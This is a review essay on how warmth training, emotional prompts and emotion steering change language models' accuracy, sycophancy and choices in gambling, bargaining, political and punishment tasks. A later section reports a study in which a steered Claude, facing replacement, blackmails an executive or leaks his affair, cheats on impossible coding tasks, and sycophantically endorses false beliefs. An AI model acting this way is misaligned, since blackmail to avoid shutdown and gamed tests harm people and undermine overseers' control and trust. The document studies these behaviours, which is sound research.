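Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a change of tone can reduce accuracy, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define warmth, which is broader than any single emotion, as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. Their training encouraged empathy, informal wording and validation.

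They took 3,667 model replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral) on the rewritten replies, so the emotion was in the models' own output. An automatic measure of warmth rose sharply in all five models, and human raters also found the new replies warmer.

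When questions had no emotional context, the trained models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on a test of resistance to conspiracy theories, and 4.9 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The average rise was 7.43 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the rise was often large in relative terms.

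Such a result could occur because any extra training on these conversations makes a model worse. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o, Llama-70b and Qwen-32b on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

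The cold models make it hard to attribute the result to the training procedure. They don't entirely isolate tone, because the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways, particularly in how much validating language they use. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve each reply's content and checked a sample of 50, but a sentence that validates a person can be hard to distinguish from one that accepts what the person has said. A model trained on many such sentences could learn to agree more as it learns to be warm.

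The results on sycophancy, the tendency to echo a user's opinions even when they are wrong, fit this explanation. When users added a false belief to the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 points when they expressed neither. In one illustration, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

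Sadness had the largest effect of any single context, widening the gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. The warm models seem to have learned which users to avoid contradicting. If friendliness simply made them careless, we would not expect the gap to vary in this way with what users expressed.

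Even so, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates on a standard test. However, Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They ask whether the cause is warmth itself or the way researchers build the training data, and propose pairing disagreeable users with warm replies that calm the situation down. That would give the model examples of being kind without giving in, which seems sensible to try for accuracy too.

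### Steering emotion up and down

Steering lets researchers vary the strength of an emotion without changing the question. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B on valence, arousal, and dominance (the sense of being in control). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that responded when the same task came with different emotional labels, then added the corresponding directions to the activations at layer 17. Each scale ran from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral.

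The tests covered logic questions (LogiQA 2.0), programming (HumanEval) and mathematics (MATH). Accuracy tended to be highest at moderate settings of all three emotional scales: valence, arousal and dominance. An arousal of +3 improved success by 4.7% relative to neutral, and the best valence settings improved it by 3.4% on average. The best dominance setting depended on task difficulty and improved success by up to 14.5%.

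These gains may be partly luck, since the best of many settings will often beat neutral by chance. The losses are harder to dismiss. For valence, the difference between the best and worst settings was 71.2% of the average score, far more than the gain over neutral, so most of the variation must come from settings that made the model worse.

Strong steering can damage text, which could explain some of the wrong answers. Sun and colleagues recorded how often the model produced a readable answer within the length limit, and it did so 33.1% more often under positive valence than under negative valence. Some of the failures under negative valence may therefore be unfinished answers. Unfinished answers don't explain the errors at the extremes of arousal and dominance, where the model finished more often but was right less often because it tended to stop reasoning too early.

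They also steered with randomly chosen features on the logic test, scaling the push to the size of the activations in the same way. Accuracy varied by only 3.4% along the valence scale, compared with 34.1% for the emotion features, so general disturbance of the activations is unlikely to explain most of the effect. The emotion features may still control something like how long the model deliberates, and respond to emotional labels only incidentally.

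The main experiments did not score emotional tone. When the model wrote stories, the researchers rated them for relevance, coherence, creativity and conciseness. The study is evidence that directions linked to emotion can affect accuracy, but it does not show how much the tone changed when accuracy did.

### Method, strength and type of question

Several of these studies share test sets, which makes it possible to compare methods on similar questions.

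| Test set | Emotional sentence from the user | Training for calm | Training for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Zhao and colleagues: within half a point in three models | Not tested | Ibrahim and colleagues: about the same |
| MedQA | Zhao and colleagues: very close to the plain question | Not tested | Ibrahim and colleagues: 8.6 points more errors |
| TruthfulQA | Not tested | Soligo and colleagues: no reduction | Ibrahim and colleagues: 8.4 points more errors |
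| MMLU | Not tested | Shah: no reduction | Ibrahim and colleagues: about the same in four of five models |

Accuracy on medical questions was stable when a user expressed an emotion but not when researchers trained a model to be warm, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation. The two studies used different models and scoring, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference between their results is large.

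Ibrahim and colleagues provide a better comparison of training and prompting. They put the same warmth instructions they had used to produce training data into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation. Accuracy fell here too, but usually by less, and less consistently across models and tests. When the question contained a false belief, performance still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. Training therefore seems to make the problem worse without being necessary for it.

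Whether changing a model's tone harms its accuracy also depends on the direction of the change. When models were trained on warm and cold versions of the same conversations, only the warm version reliably increased errors. Training Gemma to be calm did not lower its accuracy, though that was a different model and training method.

The effect of an intervention's strength is harder to judge, because an adverb in a prompt and a vector added to the activations can't be measured on the same scale. Changing "sad" to "extremely sad" had little effect, while increasing steering from moderate to extreme had a large one, but a strongly emotional sentence may still be a much weaker intervention than mild steering.

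Social content probably influences how much emotion changes accuracy, but emotion can change accuracy without it. Warm models made more errors even on plain trivia, with no one to comfort and no opinion to contradict. They made still more when the user was sad or already believed something false. Emotional sentences also had their most variable effects on SocialIQA. Warm models stayed accurate on GSM8K, where the math problems offer little opportunity to please a user with a wrong answer.

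## Do models still make the same choices in gambling, bargaining and policy questions?

Most exam questions have one right answer, which limits how much a change of tone can affect a model's reply. Replies to gambles, offers of money and political statements can vary more, and psychologists have found that emotion affects how people gamble and respond to unfair offers. Results in language models are mixed. An angry scene before a card game made little difference to average scores, but emotional prompts changed many of the offers in bargaining games. When researchers steered a model during a political questionnaire, its answers on single policies changed but its ranking of parties did not.

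### Four decks and a hidden pattern

Ho and colleagues gave language models the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists introduced in 1994 to study poor decisions in patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards. Each draw pays a fixed amount, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Gain per draw | Penalties | In the long run |
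|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | Loses money |
| B | $100 | Rare, large | Loses money |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | Makes money |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | Makes money |

In the standard version, ten draws from decks A or B bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, while ten draws from decks C or D bring in $500 and cost $250. The player isn't told this and has to learn it from losses, because A and B look better until the penalties start.

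The net score (draws from C and D minus draws from A and B) ranges from −100 to 100 over a full game, and replacing one draw from a bad deck with one from a good deck raises it by 2. Researchers usually also score each block of 20 draws to see how fast a player learns.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each played as three kinds of agent, where an agent is a model connected to software that reports results to it and carries out its choices. The Query agent sees a list of all past rounds and picks a deck. The ReAct agent writes a short piece of reasoning before each choice. The Reflexion agent keeps a brief memory of lessons, which it revises during the game. In neutral games, the Reflexion agent's learning curve was closest to people's. With GPT-oss-20b, its score rose from −4.6 in the first block to 12.2 in the second.

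The researchers ran each combination of model, agent and condition with 18 seeds, which are numbers that fix the random parts of the game. An angry game and a neutral game with the same seed had the same payoffs, so the researchers could compare them in pairs. They also rotated the positions of the good decks, because the models strongly favoured certain letters on the first draw.

Before the rules of the game, a user message asked the model how it was feeling. The reply was a scene of about 100 words that the model had written earlier. In one angry scene, a friend works hard for months but loses a job to someone who had contributed nothing. In most runs, the game that followed was a choice between four treasure chests.

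### Was the scene emotional enough?

From the models' ratings of their scenes for valence (*V*, from −1 to 1) and arousal (*A*, from 0 to 1), Ho and colleagues calculated each emotion's distance from a reference point with neutral valence and moderate arousal:

*d* = √(*V*² + (*A* − 0.5)²)

For example, a scene with a valence of −0.7 and an arousal of 0.8 has a distance of 0.76. Another measure, the spread, is the average distance of individual ratings from the average rating for that emotion.

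| Emotion | Distance from the reference point | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.849 | 0.210 |
| Anger | 0.761 | 0.132 |
| Anxiety | 0.724 | 0.150 |
| Sadness | 0.516 | 0.183 |

Happiness was the strongest emotion but the least consistent. Anger was nearly as strong and the most consistent, so the researchers made it their main emotion. They began with six models and dropped Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-Mini, whose ratings for anger and sadness overlapped.

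Ratings by a model have the weaknesses of any self-report, but people also checked the scenes. Three annotators each sorted 80 scenes into anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness, and got 73, 76 and 79 right. This is good evidence that the scenes expressed the intended emotion, but weaker evidence of how strongly they expressed it, because the annotators had no "neutral" option and had to assign even bland scenes to one of the four emotions.

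### Average scores hardly moved

Over the first 40 rounds, anger did not significantly change the net score in any of the 12 combinations of model and agent. Ho and colleagues also tested the first block, the second block and the money won, for a total of 48 comparisons. Only two had a *p*-value below 0.05. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if anger had no effect.) Both came from Qwen3 4B as a ReAct agent, whose profit fell from 17.9% to −0.4%. With 48 tests, chance alone would produce two or three such results on average.

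However, anger lowered the 40-round score in nine of the twelve combinations, raised it in two and left it the same in one. Llama 3.1 8B lost between 4 and 4.8 points in all three agent designs, which is about two draws out of 40. The paper describes the effects as inconsistent in size and direction, which is fair for the full set of measures, but 18 pairs of games are too few to rule out that anger slightly lowers scores in general.

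One of the 12 null results is almost uninformative. As a ReAct agent in the neutral condition, Qwen2.5 7B had an average score of exactly zero in both blocks, with no variation between games, and a profit of exactly zero. It probably drew equally from good and bad decks whatever the cards showed, which left very little for anger to disrupt.

### Where anger did change something

Ho and colleagues counted how many different decks each agent tried in the first ten rounds, and expressed the effect of anger as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Among Query agents, anger reduced early exploration in Qwen3 4B (*d* = −0.85) and Qwen2.5 7B (−0.87) but increased it in GPT-oss-20b (0.33) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.56).

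When angry, the Qwen2.5 7B Query agent also began a run of three identical choices about 11 rounds earlier (*d* = −1.29), while the GPT-oss-20b Query agent did so later (*d* = 0.85). The Qwen2.5 result is hard to attribute to chance, because its *p*-value of 0.0003 would remain significant after a strict correction for two dozen comparisons.

For that one agent, the measures look like this:

| Measure for the Qwen2.5 7B Query agent | Neutral | Angry | Result |
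|---|---|---|---|
| Different decks tried in the first 10 rounds | – | Fewer | *d* = −0.87 |
| Start of the first run of three identical choices | – | About 11 rounds earlier | *p* = 0.0003 |
| Net score, rounds 1–20 | −1.4 | −3.1 | *p* = 0.205 |
| Net score, rounds 21–40 | −2.7 | −8.6 | *p* = 0.108 |
| Profit | 3.5% | −9.7% | *p* = 0.226 |

Anger had no detectable effect on this agent's profit but a very large effect on when it committed, so a researcher who scored only profit would miss the change. The fall in the second block, about three draws out of 20, is the largest in the whole set, so committing early may well have hurt the agent's results, though the data can't establish this.

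Another exception is how agents recover from a bad start. For the Reflexion agents, the researchers fitted a line predicting the second-block score from the first-block score, separately for neutral and angry games. For GPT-oss-20b the two lines cross, and after a poor first block the neutral agent tended to recover more than the angry one. Qwen3 4B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, but the difference was significant only for GPT-oss-20b. The abstract's general statement that anger makes agents less sensitive to penalties is therefore based mostly on one model.

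To find out why, Ho and colleagues modelled the choices of the GPT-oss-20b Reflexion agent. In their model, the probability of choosing deck *k* is proportional to

exp(*βμ*ₖ + *γσ*ₖ), with *σ*ₖ = 1/√(*n*ₖ + 1)

Here *μ*ₖ is the average result from that deck so far, and *n*ₖ is the number of times the agent has drawn from it. An untried deck has a *σ* of 1, and a deck with eight draws has a *σ* of 1/3. A high *β* means past results strongly guide the choice, and a high *γ* means the agent favors decks it knows little about. Under anger, *β* was lower in rounds 21 to 30, and *γ* seemed higher between rounds 20 and 40.

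This is consistent with a failure to use past results, but less so with the idea that anger makes an agent stubborn, because a stubborn agent should avoid unfamiliar decks rather than seek them out. Giving less weight to past payoffs would also produce a weak recovery, so the block scores cannot distinguish that explanation from stubbornness.

Another weakness of the exceptions is that the neutral agents apparently had no scene of their own, so the comparison mixes the effect of anger with the effect of a 100-word story. Giving the neutral agents a dull scene, such as a walk to the shops, would have separated the two.

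### The comparison with people

The experiment follows a human study by De Vries, Holland and Witteman (2008), who tested 137 students in three rounds. In the first round they measured the students' existing mood. In the other two they showed a short film clip before the card game, either funny (the Muppet Show) or sad (Schindler's List).

Mood mattered in the second block, when players have seen some losses but cannot yet explain which decks are bad. Happy players averaged 6.2 and sad players 1.4. In a computerised repeat, happy players averaged 3.6 and sad players −1.7. De Vries and colleagues think that a good mood makes people trust their gut feelings, which already favour the better decks at that stage. Mood made no reliable difference in the other blocks. Sad players did better in the last block of the computerised version, but the other two rounds did not show this.

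Ho and colleagues conclude that models differ from people, since emotion did not significantly change the models' decisions on average, but the evidence for this difference is limited. The human experiments compared happiness with sadness, whereas the published tests on models compare anger with a neutral condition. The learning curves for other emotions come from only one model, acting as one kind of agent. The effect in people lasted only about 20 draws, so the lack of a long-term effect in models is not a difference between the two.

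The relevant comparison is with the second block, where the human difference was about five points, or two to three draws. In the models, the effect of anger ranged from −5.9 to 2.0 points, and most values were well short of the human difference. A consistent effect of anger as large as the human difference therefore looks unlikely. These results don't show whether a happy and a sad agent would differ.

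### An angry scene is not an angry player

Like the models' own ratings, the annotators' labels cover only the scene written before the game. During play, the Query agent wrote almost nothing that could be rated for emotion, because its reply in each round was just a letter in a fixed format.

The human study has a similar gap, since De Vries and colleagues relied on earlier tests of the film clips instead of measuring mood during the game. But moods in people are relatively long-lasting, so a sad clip can plausibly affect a 20-minute game. There is less reason to expect a similar carryover in a language model, because Ho and colleagues changed the subject from a friend's lost job to treasure chests, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity representing a character's mood in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

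The card games show that a model can have its own emotional text earlier in the conversation and still choose about as well on average. This is narrower than a tone-only effect, because it doesn't show that the model still sounded angry while it chose well. The ReAct and Reflexion agents wrote reasoning and notes as they played, and rating these for anger would have shown whether the anger persisted. Angry notes with steady game scores would indicate a tone-only effect, while calm notes could mean that the induction had worn off.

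### Dividing money

Two years earlier, *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, 2024) tested emotion in games about sharing money. In the Dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. In the Ultimatum game, a Proposer suggests a division and a Responder accepts or rejects it, but if the Responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 20%.

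Before the game, the researchers used a prompt to assign the model an emotion that was either unexplained, provoked by the other player, or caused by something unrelated. They measured offers and acceptance rates but not the tone of the replies. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from early 2024, both long superseded.

GPT-3.5's choices changed with the induced emotions. As a Dictator, it gave away about a third of the money, close to the human average of 28%. It gave more when the induced anger had an unrelated cause, as people do, and less when the other player was to blame. As a Responder with induced anger, it rejected every offer, including offers of almost the entire sum. When prompted to reason step by step, it accepted more of the generous offers, but still far fewer than would have maximized its payoff.

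GPT-4 behaved differently as a Dictator, offering exactly half under fear, happiness and disgust, and less only under anger and sadness. Even the effect of anger disappeared when it reasoned step by step first. This is why the abstract describes GPT-4 as ignoring induced emotions, with anger as the main exception.

That description does not hold in the Ultimatum game, where GPT-4's sensitivity to emotion seems to depend on its role. Every emotion except happiness made it offer less as a Proposer. As a Responder, it always accepted offers of more than half, whatever the emotion, but anger made it reject more of the other offers.

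*EAI*, an extended version by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, covered 11 models in English. Anger lowered the acceptance rate in all 11. It also lowered the Proposer's offer in nine, whereas angry people tend to offer more when their anger has an unrelated cause. GPT-4 was again among the models that emotion affected least, and disgust and fear no longer changed its offers as Proposer. The main results, from five runs at temperature zero, give only the direction of each change, so a small change in one model counts as much as a large change in another.

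### Calm reasoning, changed choices

Later researchers have used steering as well as prompts, which shows more clearly how tone and choice can separate. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave Qwen3 4B choices such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The difference in expected value is

Δ*EV* = *pG* − *S*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *G* the prize and *S* the sure amount. Here it is 0.1 × 100 − 5, or $5 in favour of the gamble. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, and without any emotion it almost always took the option with the higher expected value.

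A prompt that described the model as afraid nearly eliminated gambling, even when the gamble was the much better option. The written reasoning stayed neutral in tone: the model reasoned about what a frightened person would do, then did it. Steering the model towards fear gave its reasoning an emotional tone but changed its choices less than the prompt did, and less reliably. Those choices still depended on how good the gamble was.

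This is a strong reason not to treat tone as a measure of how much emotion has affected a decision. However, Tak and colleagues describe the contrast in tone qualitatively, so it is less precise than the choice data.

The same researchers also come close to reporting a tone-only effect. When the model answered without reasoning first, they found steering "largely cosmetic" on many tasks. But models without a reasoning step often break basic rules of consistent choice even with no emotion involved, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An unchanged average is weaker evidence of unchanged decisions in such a model than in one with consistent preferences.

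The evidence on whether reasoning reduces the effect of emotion is mixed. In GPT-4's Dictator game, step-by-step reasoning removed the effect of anger. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3 4B more rational when no emotion was induced, but also more responsive to induced emotion. Reasoning may help a model follow whatever goal it takes from the prompt, which would explain both results. That goal could be to divide the money fairly in the first case and to act frightened in the second. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

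*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the bargaining work to seven games, including the Ultimatum game and a trust game. It takes its scenarios from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and from everyday jobs, and it steers small models instead of telling them how to feel. The models' choices shifted, but the shifts were often unstable and not always in the direction expected of people.

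To check the induction, the researchers steered one layer at a time and asked the model to name its emotion from seven options. They did not score the tone of the output. At a strength of 1, anger was the top answer for 20 of 88 layers across the Qwen2.5 models, while sadness, fear, disgust and surprise were the top answer for none. In the games, the researchers steered a third of the layers together at strengths between 0.6 and 1.5, which is presumably much stronger steering. Still, the check gives little assurance that the models were in the intended condition when they chose for these four of the six emotions.

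### Policy answers and party rankings

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) used the Wahl-O-Mat instead of games. This is a German questionnaire that a public agency for civic education releases before major elections. Users mark each policy statement "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024). One statement for the 2024 European election was that the EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes. The tool then ranks the parties by how well their official positions match the user's answers. People used it more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election.

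Hollbeck and colleagues steered three open models with emotion vectors while the models responded to the statements. In Mistral 7B, pleasant emotions shifted individual answers to the left and unpleasant ones shifted them to the right. The party rankings did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions.

Both results can hold at once because a ranking absorbs small changes. Suppose there are 30 statements, and a model's answers match party X on 22 of them and party Y on 15. If steering flips one answer from X's position to Y's, X loses a match and Y gains one, so the gap shrinks by 2. After *k* such flips, a gap of *g* becomes

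*g* − 2*k*

With a gap of 7, three flips leave X ahead by 19 to 18, and a fourth puts Y ahead. A model could reverse its position on three policies without changing the order of these two parties, and on more if the gap were larger.

The paper interprets the contrast as a difference between concrete policy stance and partisan identity. That may be right, but the arithmetic of the ranking could produce the same contrast without any separate attachment to a party. If steering moved the match scores steadily without changing the parties' order, the ranking would be a less sensitive measure of the same shift. The margins between the parties' scores would help to distinguish the two explanations.

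Emotion had much less effect on the other two models. Qwen2.5 7B gave essentially fixed answers on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95%, so emotion could change few of their answers. The political result therefore rests on Mistral 7B, and one 7-billion-parameter model is a narrow basis for a claim about language models in general.

The choice of political test also matters when no emotion is involved. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues that a model's measured political bias depends on the instrument. Hollbeck and colleagues found a related problem with a vector that contrasts following moral rules with judging acts by their consequences. In Mistral 7B, the vector changed answers on a test of moral reasoning in the expected direction but had no such effect on either of their political tests. A null result on one questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that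 steering has not changed a model's judgements.

These results don't show a tone-only effect, because some of the answers changed and the audit's abstract reports no measure of tone in the output. A user who asked the steered Mistral model which party to vote for would have got the same ranking as before, but might have got a different answer about a single policy.

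## When does emotion change what a model chooses?

Emotion tends to change a model's choices when it applies to the options themselves, comes just before the decision, or gives the model a reason to act. Under these conditions, researchers have changed which tasks Claude prefers, how often it blackmails someone, whether a small model gambles and how models judge other people's behaviour. Most of these experiments recorded only a letter or a number, so they are better evidence of how emotion affects choices than of how those choices relate to tone.

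### What Claude would rather do

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities for an AI model, ranging from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone stalk an ex-partner. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities it would prefer, covering every pair in both orders (4,032 questions), and recorded which answer, A or B, was more probable.

They turned the answers into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. An activity's rating rises when Claude prefers it to another activity, and rises more if the other activity has a high rating. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated *R*₁ should win against one rated *R*₂ with probability

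*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

Two activities with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and a 400-point lead raises that chance to 91%. Being trusted with something important to someone was rated 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and defrauding elderly people of their savings 583.

The researchers then split the activities into two halves. For each of 35 emotion vectors, they added the vector to the activations on the words describing one half, left the other half unchanged, and asked all the questions again. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If a steered and an unsteered activity had started with equal ratings, the model would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. A fall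 of 303 points would lower formatting tables to the level of being "compared unfavorably to another AI system", which had a rating of 1070.

Before any steering, the researchers measured how closely each vector's activity on an option matched how much Claude liked that option. Vectors that had been more active on options Claude liked raised ratings when added, and vectors that had been more active on disliked options lowered them. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between the earlier measure and the steering effect was 0.85. General damage to the activations is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in ratings, since it would not be expected to raise or lower them so selectively.

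It is less clear what the steering changed. The researchers added the vector only to the words for certain options, so they may have changed how Claude represented those options rather than Claude's own state. A bad mood might make a person less keen on everything, but this procedure makes one option less appealing than the one next to it.

An appendix supports this reading. The researchers asked Claude to describe activities while steering the words that named them. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, Claude called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. The preference test also used a strength of 0.5, so in some comparisons Claude may barely have recognized the steered option. The preference test shows that emotion vectors can affect a choice, but a test of Claude's own condition would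 have to steer somewhere outside both options, such as at the colon before the answer.

### Blackmail and cheating on tests

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude throughout the task in their experiments on misbehaviour, which comes closer to putting the model itself into an emotional condition. In one scenario, Claude plays Alex, a company's AI assistant. Alex learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers counted how often Alex used the affair to blackmail Kyle.

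| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

These effects are large even though the steering was weak, at a tenth of the strength used in the preference test. Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, which also makes it unlikely that steering simply damaged the model.

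The percentages don't estimate how often people using Claude would encounter this behaviour. The researchers had to use an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. The scenario also gives the model a threat, a secret and very little time.

Tone changed along with the decision here. Adding the "desperate" vector made the written reasoning frantic, and subtracting the "calm" vector made it break into capitals: "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Subtracting the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, but the model then sounded confident rather than agitated and showed few moral doubts. As in the coding tasks, the researchers judged tone by reading transcripts.

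Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotion as such was also not the cause. Adding anger raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate would see an improvement at these settings, although the model was still doing serious harm. A decision measure can therefore miss a change in behaviour when the new behaviour falls outside the category it counts.

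The researchers measured cheating on seven impossible programming tasks. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. For "calm", the same change lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. The pattern was fairly consistent across tasks, although the model cheated more on some than others before any steering.

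At the same strength, the "desperate" vector made the model's reasoning frantic in the blackmail task but did not clearly change the tone of the cheating transcript that the researchers published. The setting could explain this, because a model is more likely to write emotionally about an AI that is about to be replaced than about a slow summation function.

In the published replies to another prompt, subtracting the "loving" vector changed little besides Claude's tone, while adding it also changed Claude's judgment. The user says that their paintings predict the future and asks what Claude thinks. Without steering, Claude politely disagrees and suggests a way to test the idea. With "loving" subtracted, it still disagrees, but more bluntly. With "loving" added at the same strength, it encourages the belief and suggests that the user may paint "with extraordinary intuition". A single prompt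 can't show how general this asymmetry is, but it resembles the results of training models to be warm or cold, where only warmth reliably increased errors.

### Describing an emotion and steering towards it

Steering and prompting are hard to compare when different researchers use them on different tasks. Tak and colleagues used both on the same decisions, mainly with Qwen3 4B reasoning in writing before it answered. In their gambles, prompting changed the model's choices more than steering did, while steering changed the tone of its reasoning more. This contrast held in some of their other results but not all.

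To describe the gambling choices, they fitted a curve to how often the model took the gamble at each difference in expected value:

*P*(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*τ*Δ*EV* + *b*)))

Here *τ* measures how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value between the gamble and the sure amount, and *b* measures a general tendency to accept or refuse gambles. As an invented example, suppose *τ* = 1 and *b* = 0. If the gamble is worth $5 more than the sure amount, the model accepts it 99% of the time. If fear lowers *b* to −4, that rate falls to 73%, but the model still accepts a gamble worth $10 more over 99% of the time. The model has become more cautious, but it still accepts a gamble that is worth enough.

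Steering towards fear had roughly this effect, but prompting was cruder. Under prompted fear, the curve stayed near zero over the whole range, so a better offer made almost no difference. Prompted anger had the opposite effect and made the model gamble more, even when the sure amount was worth more. A smaller steering coefficient gave a smaller shift, but milder wording did not reliably weaken the effects of prompting.

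Bets with a possible loss showed the same contrast between steering and prompting. Tak and colleagues offered the model even chances of winning one amount or losing another, to estimate how much more it weighs a loss than an equal gain. When they added fear by steering, the model required a larger gain before it would accept any loss. When they put fear in the prompt, it rejected every bet, so they could not estimate how it weighs losses.

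The researchers suggest that a prompted model treats the emotion as a premise, such as "I am afraid, so I should avoid risk." That would explain why the effects were so extreme, since a model following a rule about frightened people doesn't need to weigh fear against the size of the prize, as a frightened person does. It would also explain why the reasoning stayed neutral in tone, since stating a rule doesn't require agitation.

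Steering had a clearer effect than prompting on two tasks. People usually prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, and sadness weakens this preference. Steering towards sadness also weakened it in the model, especially when the stakes were high, while prompting for sadness slightly strengthened it. When the model had to decide how much help to give welfare recipients, steering towards either sadness or anger raised the amount, although anger lowers it in people, and prompting had no consistent effect. Neither method reliably made the model's judgements more stereotyped.

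Induced anger makes people rely more on stereotypes, apparently because they think less carefully. Tak and colleagues point out that their model reasoned at length in every condition, which may have prevented this effect. Their null result may therefore not apply to a model that answers immediately.

The prompts used "medium" wording and the steering used a coefficient of 35, so the finding that prompting had larger effects applies only to those settings. The difference in the shapes of the curves is more informative, because flattening a curve is a different kind of effect from shifting it sideways.

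Lin and colleagues gave small models strategy games, again with the emotion in the activations on every token. They removed emotional wording from the options so it could not affect the result. They scored how far a choice moved separately from whether it moved in the direction expected of people, which is sensible because a model can be very sensitive to emotion without reacting as a person would. Some models hardly responded, and others moved in the opposite direction to people.

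### Asking how the model feels

Asking a model about its feelings can affect its choice, even if the question doesn't name an emotion. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their feelings before deciding whether to punish somebody, and this made the models punish more often.

Their game has three players. The first splits 30 points with the second, either equally or unfairly, keeping at most 20. The third, an observer unaffected by the split, has 10 points and can reduce the first player's share to nothing at a cost of 0 to 9 points. Doing so gains the observer nothing, so economists use it to measure how much someone cares about fairness. The 60 rounds covered every combination of six splits and ten costs.

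GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 played the observer. The researchers created 1,017 versions of each model, each with the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant. After seeing the split, the model rated its valence and arousal from −100 to 100, made its decision, and then rated its feelings again.

The models punished far more often than people did, and mostly in an all-or-nothing way. Punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high however unfair the split became. People punished more as unfairness grew and less as the cost rose. The models, which had no use for the points, responded less to cost, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the cost was higher.

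Punishment increased as emotion ratings became more unpleasant. With cost held constant, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.19 for people. These correlations can't show that emotion caused the punishment, because an unfair split could produce both a low rating and a decision to punish without either influencing the other.

The researchers therefore also ran the game without any ratings. Asking for ratings nearly doubled the odds of punishment (a coefficient of 0.67 in the statistical model), which would raise a 50% chance to 66%. Compared with the increase in people, the increase was larger for GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models and about the same for o3-mini.

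This is good evidence that asking for a rating changes the decision. The paper includes a control that could show whether the emotion in the rating is responsible, in which players instead solve a small arithmetic problem on the same kind of grid. A figure caption describes an arithmetic version of the prompt for models, but the paper reports the comparison only for people, 76 who rated their emotions and 66 who did arithmetic. The results therefore don't show whether any extra question would have raised punishment by the models.

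Even the human comparison is less certain than it looks, because the researchers seem to have counted about ten scores per person as if each came from a different person. The test has 1,418 degrees of freedom, which normally reflects the number of independent observations, but only 142 people took part.

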